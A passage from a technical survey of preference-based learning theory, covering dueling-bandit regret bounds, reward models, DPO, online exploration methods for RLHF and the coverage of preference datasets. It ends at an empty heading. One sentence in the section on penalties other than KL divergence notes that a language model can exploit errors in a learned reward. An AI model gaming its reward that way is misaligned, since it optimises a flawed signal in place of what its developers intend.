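**The reward range.** The main term does not depend on κ, but the theorem applies only when T exceeds a threshold T₀, which guarantees that the first round is long enough. Kayal and colleagues define T₀ by an inequality and do not work out its size, but the inequality implies that T₀ grows at least as fast as κ⁴. When the reward range R_max is large, κ is close to e^(R_max), so each extra unit of range multiplies T₀ by at least about 55.

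| Reward range R_max | κ | κ⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 670 |
| 3 | 22 | 240,000 |
| 6 | 405 | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 22,028 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

A learner that uses ratings has no such threshold, because ratings with fixed noise are equally precise whether the two outcomes are close or far apart.

When two outcomes have nearly equal utility, one duel is as informative about the difference as two ratings that each have noise with a standard deviation of √2. If people could rate with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take eight duels to replace each pair of ratings. When the utilities differ by 5, a duel is about 1/38 as informative as one between nearly equal outcomes.

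**The number of outcomes.** Kayal and colleagues say that their outcomes may form a continuum, but their confidence intervals contain the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so that number must be finite. Ma and Scarlett point out that most upper bounds for ratings have the same restriction, and that a fine grid usually removes it. A grid with 100 values for each of ten settings has 10²⁰ points, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 46, so the grid adds little to the number of duels. However, MR-LPF searches all pairs of remaining outcomes to choose each duel, which would be impossible on this grid.

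The confidence intervals widen with B, the bound on the utility's norm. A utility with narrow peaks needs a large B. The designer must know B, κ and the kernel. If the true utility is rougher than the kernel allows, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The experiments fall well outside the theorem's range. Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on synthetic functions and on Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants, with reviewers' ratings as the true utility. MR-LPF had lower regret in every test, averaged over 60 runs. The Yelp utilities ranged from −3 to 3, which makes R_max as large as 6, and the test used only 2,000 duels. The researchers also tuned the width of the confidence intervals on this dataset to a multiplier of 0.1, whereas the theorem's formula gives more than 9 for 95% confidence. The results support MR-LPF as a practical method when it eliminates options much more aggressively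 than the proof allows.

### GINOP: choosing both outcomes together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend the analysis from kernels to any class of reward functions. Their version of the eluder dimension reduces the importance of lopsided duels. Let s be the true reward difference in a duel and s_f the difference under a candidate f. The duel counts as surprising at scale ε if some candidate meets two conditions:

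- on the earlier duels, its total expected Bradley–Terry loss is at most ε² above that of the true reward function;
- on this duel, σ'(s)·(s − s_f)² is greater than ε², where σ' is the slope of σ.

As before, the dimension is the length of the longest sequence of surprises. Suppose a candidate overestimates a difference by 2. The weighted squared error is 1 if the true difference is 0, but only 0.027 if the true difference is 5, because the overestimate then raises the win probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. The ordinary eluder dimension treats both errors as equally large, which is why it grows with κ.

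The algorithm, GINOP, keeps every candidate that fits the answers almost as well as the best-fitting function f̂. It then picks the pair (x, x') that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x, x'),

where ω is the largest disagreement among these candidates about the difference between x and x'. For example, suppose A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the candidates disagree by 0.2 about A against B, by 1.0 about A against C, and by 0.9 about B against C. The totals are 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9, so GINOP compares A with C. A duel of A with itself would also score 2.0, since ω is zero.

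The regret of each duel is at most ω for the chosen pair, and the new dimension limits how quickly these values can add up. Ignoring logarithms, total regret is at most about

2·√(T · D · log N) + κ · D² · log N,

where D is the dimension and N is a covering number of the class. The 2 comes from the slope of σ at zero, which is ¼, because GINOP's choices eventually concentrate on pairs of nearly best outcomes.

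For rewards that are linear in d features, the bound becomes 2d√T + κd³. Li, Zhao and Gu proved in 2024 that no algorithm can improve on d√T in the worst case, so GINOP's rate is optimal in T and d apart from logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite this lower bound but do not prove one for general classes. With ten features and rewards from −5 to 5, the second term exceeds the first until about 10¹² duels, ignoring the formula's hidden constants.

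For kernels, D is at most of order γ_T, and the bound is about γ_T·√T + κ·γ_T³. Even without the second term, this is looser than Kayal and colleagues' result by a factor of √γ_T. For a Matérn kernel, the first term dominates only if ν > 3d/2, which for ν = 2.5 means only d = 1. The bound then grows as T^(2/3), compared with T^(7/12) for MR-LPF. The claim that preferences are as efficient as direct rewards is well supported for linear rewards but not for kernels in general, where MR-LPF has the better guarantee.

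In a simulation with a one-dimensional test function, 30 outcomes and 2,000 duels, GINOP and MR-LPF had similar regret, and both did better than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB. GINOP has the practical advantage of using all past answers without fixed rounds. But nobody has an efficient way to compute ω for general classes.

### Comparing whole trajectories

In the problems so far, the learner chooses the outcomes directly. But a robot or game-playing program chooses only its actions, and chance partly determines what happens next. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) study this case in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*. In each episode, two policies start from the same state and act for H steps. The judge then picks one of the two trajectories, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model applied to the difference in total reward. The reward for each step lies between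 0 and 1, and both the reward and the next-state probabilities are smooth functions in a known kernel space.

Their algorithm, PROSTO, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a reward function for single steps to all the past answers, with a penalty on its norm.
2. Draw two random functions from a Gaussian process, with more variation where past comparisons have been less informative. Add one to each policy's reward estimate.
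3. Work backwards from the last step to estimate the total future reward of each action, using the transitions seen so far.
4. Run both policies, each taking the action with the highest estimate, and ask the judge to compare the trajectories.

The random functions encourage exploration. Algorithms that receive a reward at each step can add a fixed bonus for unfamiliar states and actions, but here the bonus would depend on the whole trajectory, which nobody knows in advance. A random function is available from the start and can be evaluated one step at a time.

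The drawback is that random functions of this kind are too rough to belong to the kernel space. The proof needs a limited set of functions that covers all the estimates the algorithm might produce. Pavlovic and colleagues show that a random draw is very likely to lie close to some function in the space with a moderately large norm, which keeps the cover small enough.

With b = 1 + 2ν/d, regret after a large number of episodes K is at most about

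κ · H^2.5 · K^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))).

The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret approaches zero for every Matérn kernel, though sometimes extremely slowly. Here d counts the numbers that describe the state and action together. With ν = 2.5, halving the average regret takes about 10 times as many episodes when d = 1 and about a billion times as many when d = 10. The factors were 5 and 64 for choosing outcomes directly. κ also multiplies the whole bound. Total rewards can differ by up to H, so κ is about 22,000 for 10 steps and nearly 500 million for 20.

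The best methods for step-by-step rewards partly avoid this problem by dividing the space into small regions and fitting a simple model in each. ARC-DUELLI also divides the space, but it needs to be able to sample outcomes from any cube it tests. With trajectories, the learner cannot decide in advance which regions to visit, because the transitions are random. A single trajectory may also pass through many regions, and the judge gives only one answer, about the total. If a 20-step walk crosses five regions and loses, the learner cannot tell from that answer which region was responsible.

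Pavlovic and colleagues write that dividing the domain is the only known way to get optimal rates for kernel decision processes, so a better bound for trajectory feedback would need a different technique. It is not known whether PROSTO's rate can be improved to the optimal one.

### Learning the features with a neural network

All these kernel methods need a kernel that suits the problem. A neural network could instead learn from the comparisons which outcomes are similar. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on past comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty for moving away from its initial weights. Its NDB-UCB algorithm first picks the outcome with the highest predicted reward, then the one that maximizes predicted reward plus a bonus for differing from the first. The NDB-TS variant picks the second outcome by Thompson sampling.

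Verma and colleagues prove that regret grows at most as d̃·√T, times a factor that includes κ. The effective dimension d̃ plays the same role as information gain. This guarantee holds only if the network is wide enough. Among other conditions, the number m of units in each layer must satisfy

m/(log m)³ ≥ C · κ³ · T¹⁴ · L²¹ / λ¹¹,

where L is the number of layers, λ is the strength of the penalty and C absorbs the remaining constants. Doubling the number of duels therefore requires a network more than 16,000 times as wide. For 2,000 duels, T¹⁴ alone is about 10⁴⁶. The experiments used a width of 50.

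The extreme width also undermines the purpose of using a network. In such a wide network, training barely changes each weight, and the output is almost exactly a linear function of features fixed at the start. These features define the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's design and not on the answers. The proof therefore covers another fixed kernel and doesn't account for any benefit from learning features.

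The theorem also assumes a finite number of outcomes per round and rewards between −1 and 1. For regret to grow more slowly than T, d̃ must grow more slowly than √T. Kayal and colleagues warn that information gain can grow faster than √T for neural tangent kernels, so the condition on d̃ is a substantial assumption.

In simulations with five outcomes per round and five features, the neural algorithms had lower regret than three linear methods on a squared and a cosine reward. Neither reward is linear, so the comparison mainly shows that the network can represent functions the baselines can't. The squared reward also averaged about 5.6, well outside the range the theorem allows. To stay closer to practice, Verma and colleagues recomputed the features from the current weights each round, so the tested algorithms could learn features in a way the analysed ones could not. Ben Yahmed and colleagues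 later found that GINOP had lower regret than both neural algorithms on a cosine reward with ten features and 30 outcomes.

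## Language-model responses: too many to list, and rewards that differ widely

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. This set is finite, so a best response exists, but no computer could store a reward for every response.

Learning from a moderate number of comparisons may still be possible with this many responses, because the number of outcomes enters Kayal and colleagues' confidence intervals only through its natural logarithm, which is about 1,151 here. However, no computation can visit every response. Rewards can also differ so widely that most comparisons have a predictable result, and the learner gains very little information from them.

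### Scoring responses that nobody has judged

The Bradley–Terry model suits a small number of players who meet often. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on competing chatbots' answers, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with the data for training reward models, where each response typically appears in one comparison. N responses then have only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least about N log N. The pairs also share no responses, so separate scores could show only which response won each pair.

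Reward models therefore compute the reward from an embedding, a list of d numbers that a language model produces for a prompt and response. Responses with similar embeddings get similar rewards, including responses that nobody has judged.

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate for a simple neural network trained on embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted preference probabilities falls as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the embedding dimension, and s is larger for smoother preferences. The error in the reward difference between two responses is roughly the square root of the probability error, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response.

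When s = 4 and embeddings have 10 numbers, halving the error in reward differences takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 1,000 numbers it takes 2⁵⁰² times as many, and real embeddings often have thousands. The theorem shows that the method works with unlimited data, but it does not explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. They are probably enough because the reward depends on only a few features of the embedding. The proof also assumes that the embedding contains everything that affects the reward and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

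### Bradley–Terry or an ordinary classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so the Bradley–Terry loss is optional. They instead label every winner 1 and every loser 0, train an ordinary classifier on single responses, and use its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a typical opponent. If all the opponents for a prompt come from the same language model, this chance rises with the response's true reward, so the ranking within each prompt is correct.

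They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each new reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The classifiers usually did better, and their performance fell less as errors became more common, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so a mismatch between the formula and the labels cannot explain that model's weaker results.

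Picking the best of 500 responses requires only that the rewards rank them in the correct order. Training a language model on the rewards usually also depends on the size of the differences between them, so the result may not hold for training.

### A sum over every possible response

Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, often the version from before preference training. For one prompt, the objective is

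J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all responses y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models write y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the models are identical. A larger β keeps them closer together.

Collecting the terms gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π*(y)),

with π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z and Z = Σ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

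The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, so J is largest when π = π*. The formula for this best model is exact, but its partition function, Z, has 10⁵⁰⁰ terms.

Estimating Z from a sample can fail badly. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response in a million has a reward of 2, while the rest have a reward of 0. The rare response has a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it accounts for 99.8% of Z. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference model would almost certainly miss it.

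Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this in 2023, called direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry model uses only such differences. If y⁺ beat y⁻, the loss becomes

−log σ(β·log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

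The probability of a 100-token response is the product of 100 token probabilities, which is easy to compute. DPO can therefore train the language model without a separate reward model. With β = 0.1, for example, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's corresponds to a reward gap of 0.14. A gap of 1 requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

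Z cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt, because it differs between prompts. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts can improve a reward model, but DPO can't easily use such comparisons. DPO also doesn't determine which responses to compare.

### Comparisons with a much worse response

Suppose two good responses have rewards that differ by δ, and the judge compares each of them with an opponent whose reward is about R lower. Their chances of winning are σ(R) and roughly σ(R) + σ'(R)·δ. The variance of a single answer is σ(R)(1 − σ(R)), which equals σ'(R), so the win rate over n answers has a standard deviation of √(σ'(R)/n). This is as small as the difference between the two win rates, σ'(R)·δ, when

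n = 1/(σ'(R)·δ²).

The table uses δ = 0.5. The last column repeats the calculation for a judge who answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. High confidence would take several times as many comparisons.

| Gap R to the opponent | Chance of beating the opponent | Comparisons needed | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 | 5,900 |
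| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 | 114 million |

For a large gap, σ'(R) is close to e^(−R), so each extra point in the gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. Random answers increase that number much further, because they add noise that does not shrink as the gap grows. Comparing the two good responses directly would take only about as many comparisons as in the first row, so most of the extra comparisons come from comparing the good responses with a much worse one.

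Gaps of this size are plausible for questions with one correct answer. If a judge prefers the correct answer 9,999 times in 10,000, the Bradley–Terry gap is 9.2.

The same problem appears as the factor κ in regret bounds for neural reward models. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) reduces this factor in Verma and colleagues' bound to √κ, which makes the bound about 150 times smaller for rewards between −5 and 5. For yes/no feedback on single outcomes with linear log-odds, *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) had already removed κ from the main term, leaving it in a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

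### Why optimistic methods can stall

In online training, the language model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the model learns from the judge's answers before writing more. The simplest version, iterative DPO, relies on the model's randomness to produce useful variety. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a more active method, XPO. Like the similar methods VPO and SELM, XPO adds a bonus for optimism, so that among reward functions that fit the judge's answers about equally well, the learner favours one that gives a higher value of J.

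The guarantees for all three methods get exponentially worse as the reward range R_max grows. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) traces this to one step in the proofs. The proofs use the answers to bound the error in the estimated preference probabilities, then divide that bound by the slope of σ to bound the error in the rewards. If the opponent may be R_max worse, the division multiplies the error bound by about e^(R_max). Errors shrink as 1/√n with n comparisons, so the number of comparisons needed grows as e^(2·R_max). The calculation above gave only e^R because it used the low variance of one-sided answers.

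Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the methods themselves can be this slow. In their first example, three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. VPO measures rewards relative to a fixed baseline, which here consists mostly of the best response. If the first comparison omits that response, it remains uncertain how much better the other two might be. The optimistic learner therefore favours them, but it draws both sides of the next comparison from its current policy, so it compares the two poor responses with each other and gains no information about the best one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the learner allows for. For r_max/β = 20, that is about 240 million rounds.

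Drawing one response from the reference model, as XPO and SELM do, can also fail. In the second example, the reference model nearly always writes a terrible response. Both of the other responses beat it every time, so these comparisons don't show that one of them is two points better than the other.

Li and Yan solve both problems by comparing each new policy with the previous one and updating the baseline as the policy changes. Their algorithm's regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), and its other factors are polynomial. But those factors include at least the square of the number of responses, so the bound is useful only for short lists of responses.

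### SE-POPO: replacing the opponent as the model improves

Chen and colleagues make two changes to the optimistic methods. The first is a bonus based on preferences instead of rewards. With a fixed opponent model π_sam, the learner picks the reward function that maximises

−(Bradley–Terry loss) + α · (predicted chance that the model's response beats the opponent's).

The corresponding regret is the best response's chance of beating the opponent minus the chosen response's chance. Chen and colleagues prove that total regret grows at most as √(dT), plus a term for the penalty β, where d is the number of features that describe preferences. The bound does not contain R_max because the proof never converts probabilities into rewards. Their procedure, POPO, can train the language model directly by the same substitution as in DPO.

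If the opponent is weak, a small regret in win probability can still mean a large difference in reward. The second change is therefore to run POPO about R_max times, using each run's result as the opponent in the next. The full method is called SE-POPO.

Suppose the first opponent's reward is 10 points below the best response's, each later run uses the previous run's model as its opponent, and every run ends within 5 percentage points of the best possible win rate. The best response beats the first opponent 99.995% of the time, so the first new model must win about 95%. If all its responses are equally good, this puts it 2.9 points above the opponent and 7.1 below the best response. Four more runs reduce that gap to 4.1, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points. To reach a gap of 0.2 in a single run against the original opponent, the model's win rate would have to be within 0.001 percentage points of the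 best. At the 1/√T rate, this takes about 25 million times as many comparisons as one of the five runs.

The proof converts preferences back into rewards only when the opponent is good enough. Let y* be the best response, y the model's response and y' the opponent's. If y is at most one point better than y', then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max · [P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y')].

To see why, first suppose y* beats y' more than 80% of the time. Since y beats y' at most 73% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05, so the right-hand side is at least R_max, which no reward gap can exceed. The same is true if y beats y' less than 45% of the time, because y* beats y' at least half the time. In the remaining cases, both responses are close enough in reward to y' for the slope of σ to be well above 1/20.

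To find a policy within ε of the best, SE-POPO needs at most about

d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε²

comparisons, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The final error contains a factor of R_max³: one R_max comes from the inequality above, one from adding up errors over the runs, and one from the possible cost of a bad opponent. Solving for the number of comparisons squares this to R_max⁶, and the R_max runs supply the seventh factor.

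| Reward range R_max | R_max⁷ | e^(2·R_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 485 million |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Ignoring constants, the polynomial is smaller once R_max exceeds about 6.6.

The exponential dependence on the reward range may still be present in d. The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. If the rewards are linear instead, σ makes the probabilities nonlinear. An appendix covers more general models by replacing d with a measure similar to the eluder dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that the standard eluder dimension for such models grows with κ, and therefore exponentially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues do not show that their measure avoids this growth.

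The bound also requires the penalty to be nearly zero, with β well below 1/√T. For a million comparisons, β would have to be well below 0.001, but the experiments used 0.1.

### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. The table's first two columns show that judge's average scores. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are public tests of chatbot answers that use a different judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 figure corrects for answer length.

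| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | −2.33 | −0.02 | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | −2.09 | 0.60 | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | −2.03 | 0.61 | 40.1% | 8.39 |

The model started at 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.69 on MT-Bench, so most of the improvement came from online training in general. SE-POPO has the best result in every column, but it is barely ahead of XPO on the training judge's scores. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, though Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to choose the bonus weight for both methods. They do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

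In their experiments, they left out one part of the bonus they had analysed, because it requires the model to write new responses during each update, which was too slow. They prove that the guarantee still holds without this part when β is small. The remaining bonus lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, which also encourages longer responses, and SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than those of iterative DPO. In the third round, they set the bonus to zero for both XPO and SE-POPO.

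All three methods also sampled both responses from the current model, so the table compares their bonuses but does not test the staged opponents or the effect of a wider reward range.

A smaller experiment with iterative DPO tested the choice of opponent. In one version, both responses came from the current model; in the other, one came from the starting model. After three rounds, the first version had a 91.2% win rate against the starting model and the second had 89.4%. The paper's table lists average scores of −2.63 for the first version and −0.02 for the second, but these entries appear to be swapped, since −0.02 is iterative DPO's score in the main results and the text describes the second version as the one that stopped improving. If so, training against the weaker opponent lowered the average reward by 2.6 points but the win rate by only about two percentage points. That would match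 the theory's prediction and support changing the opponent more strongly than the main results do.

### Sampling without a bonus

A strong penalty may make a bonus unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that fits a reward function to the answers and then uses the corresponding policy π* without adjusting for uncertainty. Each comparison pairs a response from this policy with one from the reference model.

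With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula for π* implies that no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely, or as unlikely, as under the reference model. The learner therefore never stops trying any response that the reference model might write. Small errors in the reward also do little harm, because J is flat near its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the squared error. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t after t rounds, and adding this up over T rounds gives log T. The regret is at most about

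e^(1/β) · d · log T,

where d is a version of the eluder dimension.

This regret differs from that in the √T results in earlier sections because it compares the learner with the best policy under the penalty, which keeps producing some worse responses forever. The factor e^(1/β) is also large for realistic penalties. It is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1, and 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible actions, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

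Greedy sampling is close to the version of iterative DPO that stalled in Chen and colleagues' experiment, since both take one response from a fixed, weaker model. The two results are compatible because their reward ranges differ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response beats another more than 73% of the time, so every comparison remains informative. In the experiment, however, average scores rose by several points during training.

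*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the bound. For numerical ratings, it bounds the regret of greedy sampling by about (1/β)·e^(2/β)·(log T)², and it extends the analysis to comparisons. Optimistic methods have a bound of about (1/β)·d·log T, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee when d exceeds e^(2/β)·log T. For a million rounds, d would have to exceed about 100 if β = 1, 300,000 if β = 0.2, and 7 billion if β = 0.1. Greedy sampling therefore has the advantage only when the penalty is strong or the class of rewards is very complex.

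### Penalties other than KL divergence

A language model can exploit errors in the learned reward by moving towards responses for which there is little data, and some researchers have tried other penalties to prevent this. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the theory to penalties of the form

β · Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t·log t gives the usual KL penalty. For many other choices, the best policy is

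π*(y) = π_ref(y) · h((r(y) − λ)/β),

where h is the inverse of the derivative f', and λ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finding λ involves all the responses, just as finding Z does. It also cancels in the same way, since r(y) − r(y') equals β times the difference between the values of f' at the two probability ratios.

Their optimistic algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret is at most about (C/β)·d·log T, where C is the largest value of h'/h. For the usual KL penalty, C = 1, so there is no factor of e^(1/β). C can be much larger for other penalties. Forward KL, which swaps the two models in the divergence, has f(t) = −log t, and C is then the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability. Suppose β = 0.1, one response has a reward of 1, and all others have a reward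 of 0. If the reference model gives that one response a one-in-a-million chance, then C ≈ 900,000. The bound grows as log T for all these penalties, but the constant can be too large for the bound to be useful.

### Which methods can run on a language model

Most optimistic algorithms with strong guarantees compute the uncertainty about a response by searching over pairs of reward functions. Wu and colleagues describe this search as computationally demanding, and their 2026 paper gives a second algorithm that avoids it. That algorithm chooses responses based on how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the reward, and its shortfall after T rounds is at most of order 1/T. XPO and SE-POPO also avoid the search, by adding a single term to the DPO loss.

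DEPO, a successor to POPO, adds an uncertainty estimate that takes little enough computation to use with a language model (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It represents each response by averaging a frozen model's final-layer activations over the response's tokens and compressing the result. The exploration bonus is larger when two responses differ in ways that past comparisons have rarely covered. Each new answer requires only a small update to one matrix.

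Zhang and colleagues report better results than several earlier methods, including on public benchmarks. Their theory is less practical because it multiplies the uncertainty by κ, which is exponential in the largest possible reward gap. Their implementation instead scales the bonus by the typical uncertainty of past comparisons. Like Chen and colleagues, they compute the bonus on stored responses instead of generating new ones.

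| Method | Second response comes from | Main weakness of the guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference model | Exponential in R_max | Language model, with the current model as opponent |
| SE-POPO | Result of the previous run | R_max⁷, and d may be exponential | Language model, with a simplified bonus and the current model as opponent |
| DEPO | A recent version of the model | Confidence width exponential in the reward gap | Language model, with a simplified bonus |
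| Li and Yan's algorithm | Previous policy | Polynomial in the number of responses | Analysis only |
| Greedy sampling | Reference model | Exponential in 1/β | Simulation with six actions |

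## Choosing which responses to compare: best-of-N data

Even a million comparisons cover almost none of the possible pairs of language model responses, so the learned reward depends heavily on which pairs developers include. The online methods above choose pairs while the language model trains. But developers often finish a dataset before training starts, and its pairs then depend on how they generate the winning and losing responses.

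### What a set of comparisons determines

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of assuming a hidden reward. Their conditional preference distribution gives, for two responses to the same prompt, the probability that y wins when the data contain a comparison of y with y':

ω(y preferred to y') = P(y, y') / (P(y, y') + P(y', y)),

where P(y, y') is the share of the dataset in which y is the winner and y' the loser. These probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly if and only if each response has a positive number h(y) such that P(y, y')/P(y', y) = h(y)/h(y') for every pair in the data. The reward is then log h(y).

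This condition holds whenever developers draw winners from one distribution, p₊, and losers independently from another, p₋. The reward is then

r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

Suppose A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the winners, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers. Their rewards are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. If the winner and loser are independent, A beats C in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons and loses to it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The odds are 15 to 1, and ln 15 = 2.71 is the gap between the rewards of A and C. Reward gaps also match the log odds in ordinary pairwise comparisons, without this independence, if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

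Developers can make winners and losers independent by taking winners from a good model and losers from a bad one. Nobody has to judge the responses, and the reward measures only how much more often the good model writes a response than the bad model does, so an excellent answer that both write equally often gets a reward of 0. If developers create each winner by editing a loser, the two are dependent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

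Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch with two synthetic datasets. Both had the same closest Bradley–Terry reward, but only one followed the Bradley–Terry formula. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards fitted to both datasets came close to that reward. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry data and 6.6 for the other dataset. More data cannot remove all of the 6.6-point error.

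### Margin and connectivity

The margin of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two responses. A learner ranks the pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin.

Connectivity, written λ, measures how well the training comparisons limit such errors across the test outcomes. For each pair of candidate reward functions f and g, we can divide their mean squared disagreement about reward gaps in the training comparisons by the variance of f − g across the test outcomes. λ is the smallest such ratio over all pairs. If λ is small, two candidates can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree about the test outcomes.

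Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 99% of comparisons are between A and B and 1% between B and C. Two candidates that differ only in C's reward, by one point, disagree on 1% of comparisons, so their mean squared disagreement is 0.01. The variance of their difference across the three outcomes is 2/9, so the ratio is 0.045. No other pair of candidates has a noticeably lower ratio, so connectivity is about 0.045. If the two kinds of comparison were equally common, it would be 1.5.

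With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.07 for A and B but 0.71 for B and C, although both true gaps are 1. C has about a 10% chance of winning at least half of its ten comparisons, in which case the learner ranks it level with or above B, and a 4% chance of losing all ten, in which case no finite reward fits best. Splitting the comparisons evenly between the two pairs would give both gaps a standard error of 0.10.

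Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the candidates include the true reward, the mean squared error in reward gaps is at most a constant times

(1/λ) · (1/c_B) · (complexity + M_B · √(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here n is the number of comparisons, all rewards lie between −B and B, c_B is the slope of σ at 2B, and M_B is the largest possible loss on one comparison. "Complexity" is the Rademacher complexity of the candidates' reward differences, which typically falls as 1/√n. Connectivity matters, as the bound implies, but the bound overstates its effect. Under the bound, the uneven split needs about 1,100 times as many comparisons as the even one for the same guarantee, while the standard errors suggest that 50 times as many would be enough.

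### Testing the two measures

The main experiments used 16 artificial items and a small neural network that scored how well one item matched another. A second network of the same design learned these scores from comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues varied the losers from mostly poor items to mostly good ones, and adjusted the winners to keep the true reward the same. Connectivity was about 4 when the losers were slightly worse than average, 0.03 when they were nearly all poor, and 0.006 when they were nearly all good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

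Another experiment multiplied the true reward by a factor β and chose the losers' distribution to make connectivity as high as possible. A larger β widens the margins but concentrates the winners on a few items, which lowers connectivity. Choosing losers this way raised connectivity at every β but improved accuracy only when β was large. When β was small, the margins were too small to rank items reliably, however well the comparisons covered them. The method also needs the true reward to construct the pairs, so developers cannot use it directly.

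In a test on real data, they trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of instructions and responses, with labels from the reward model Skywork V2.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
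| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity could explain why it beat two safety datasets with larger margins. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and the connectivity estimates look unreliable. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback on its own test set is 0.0009.

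### How best-of-N pairs are built

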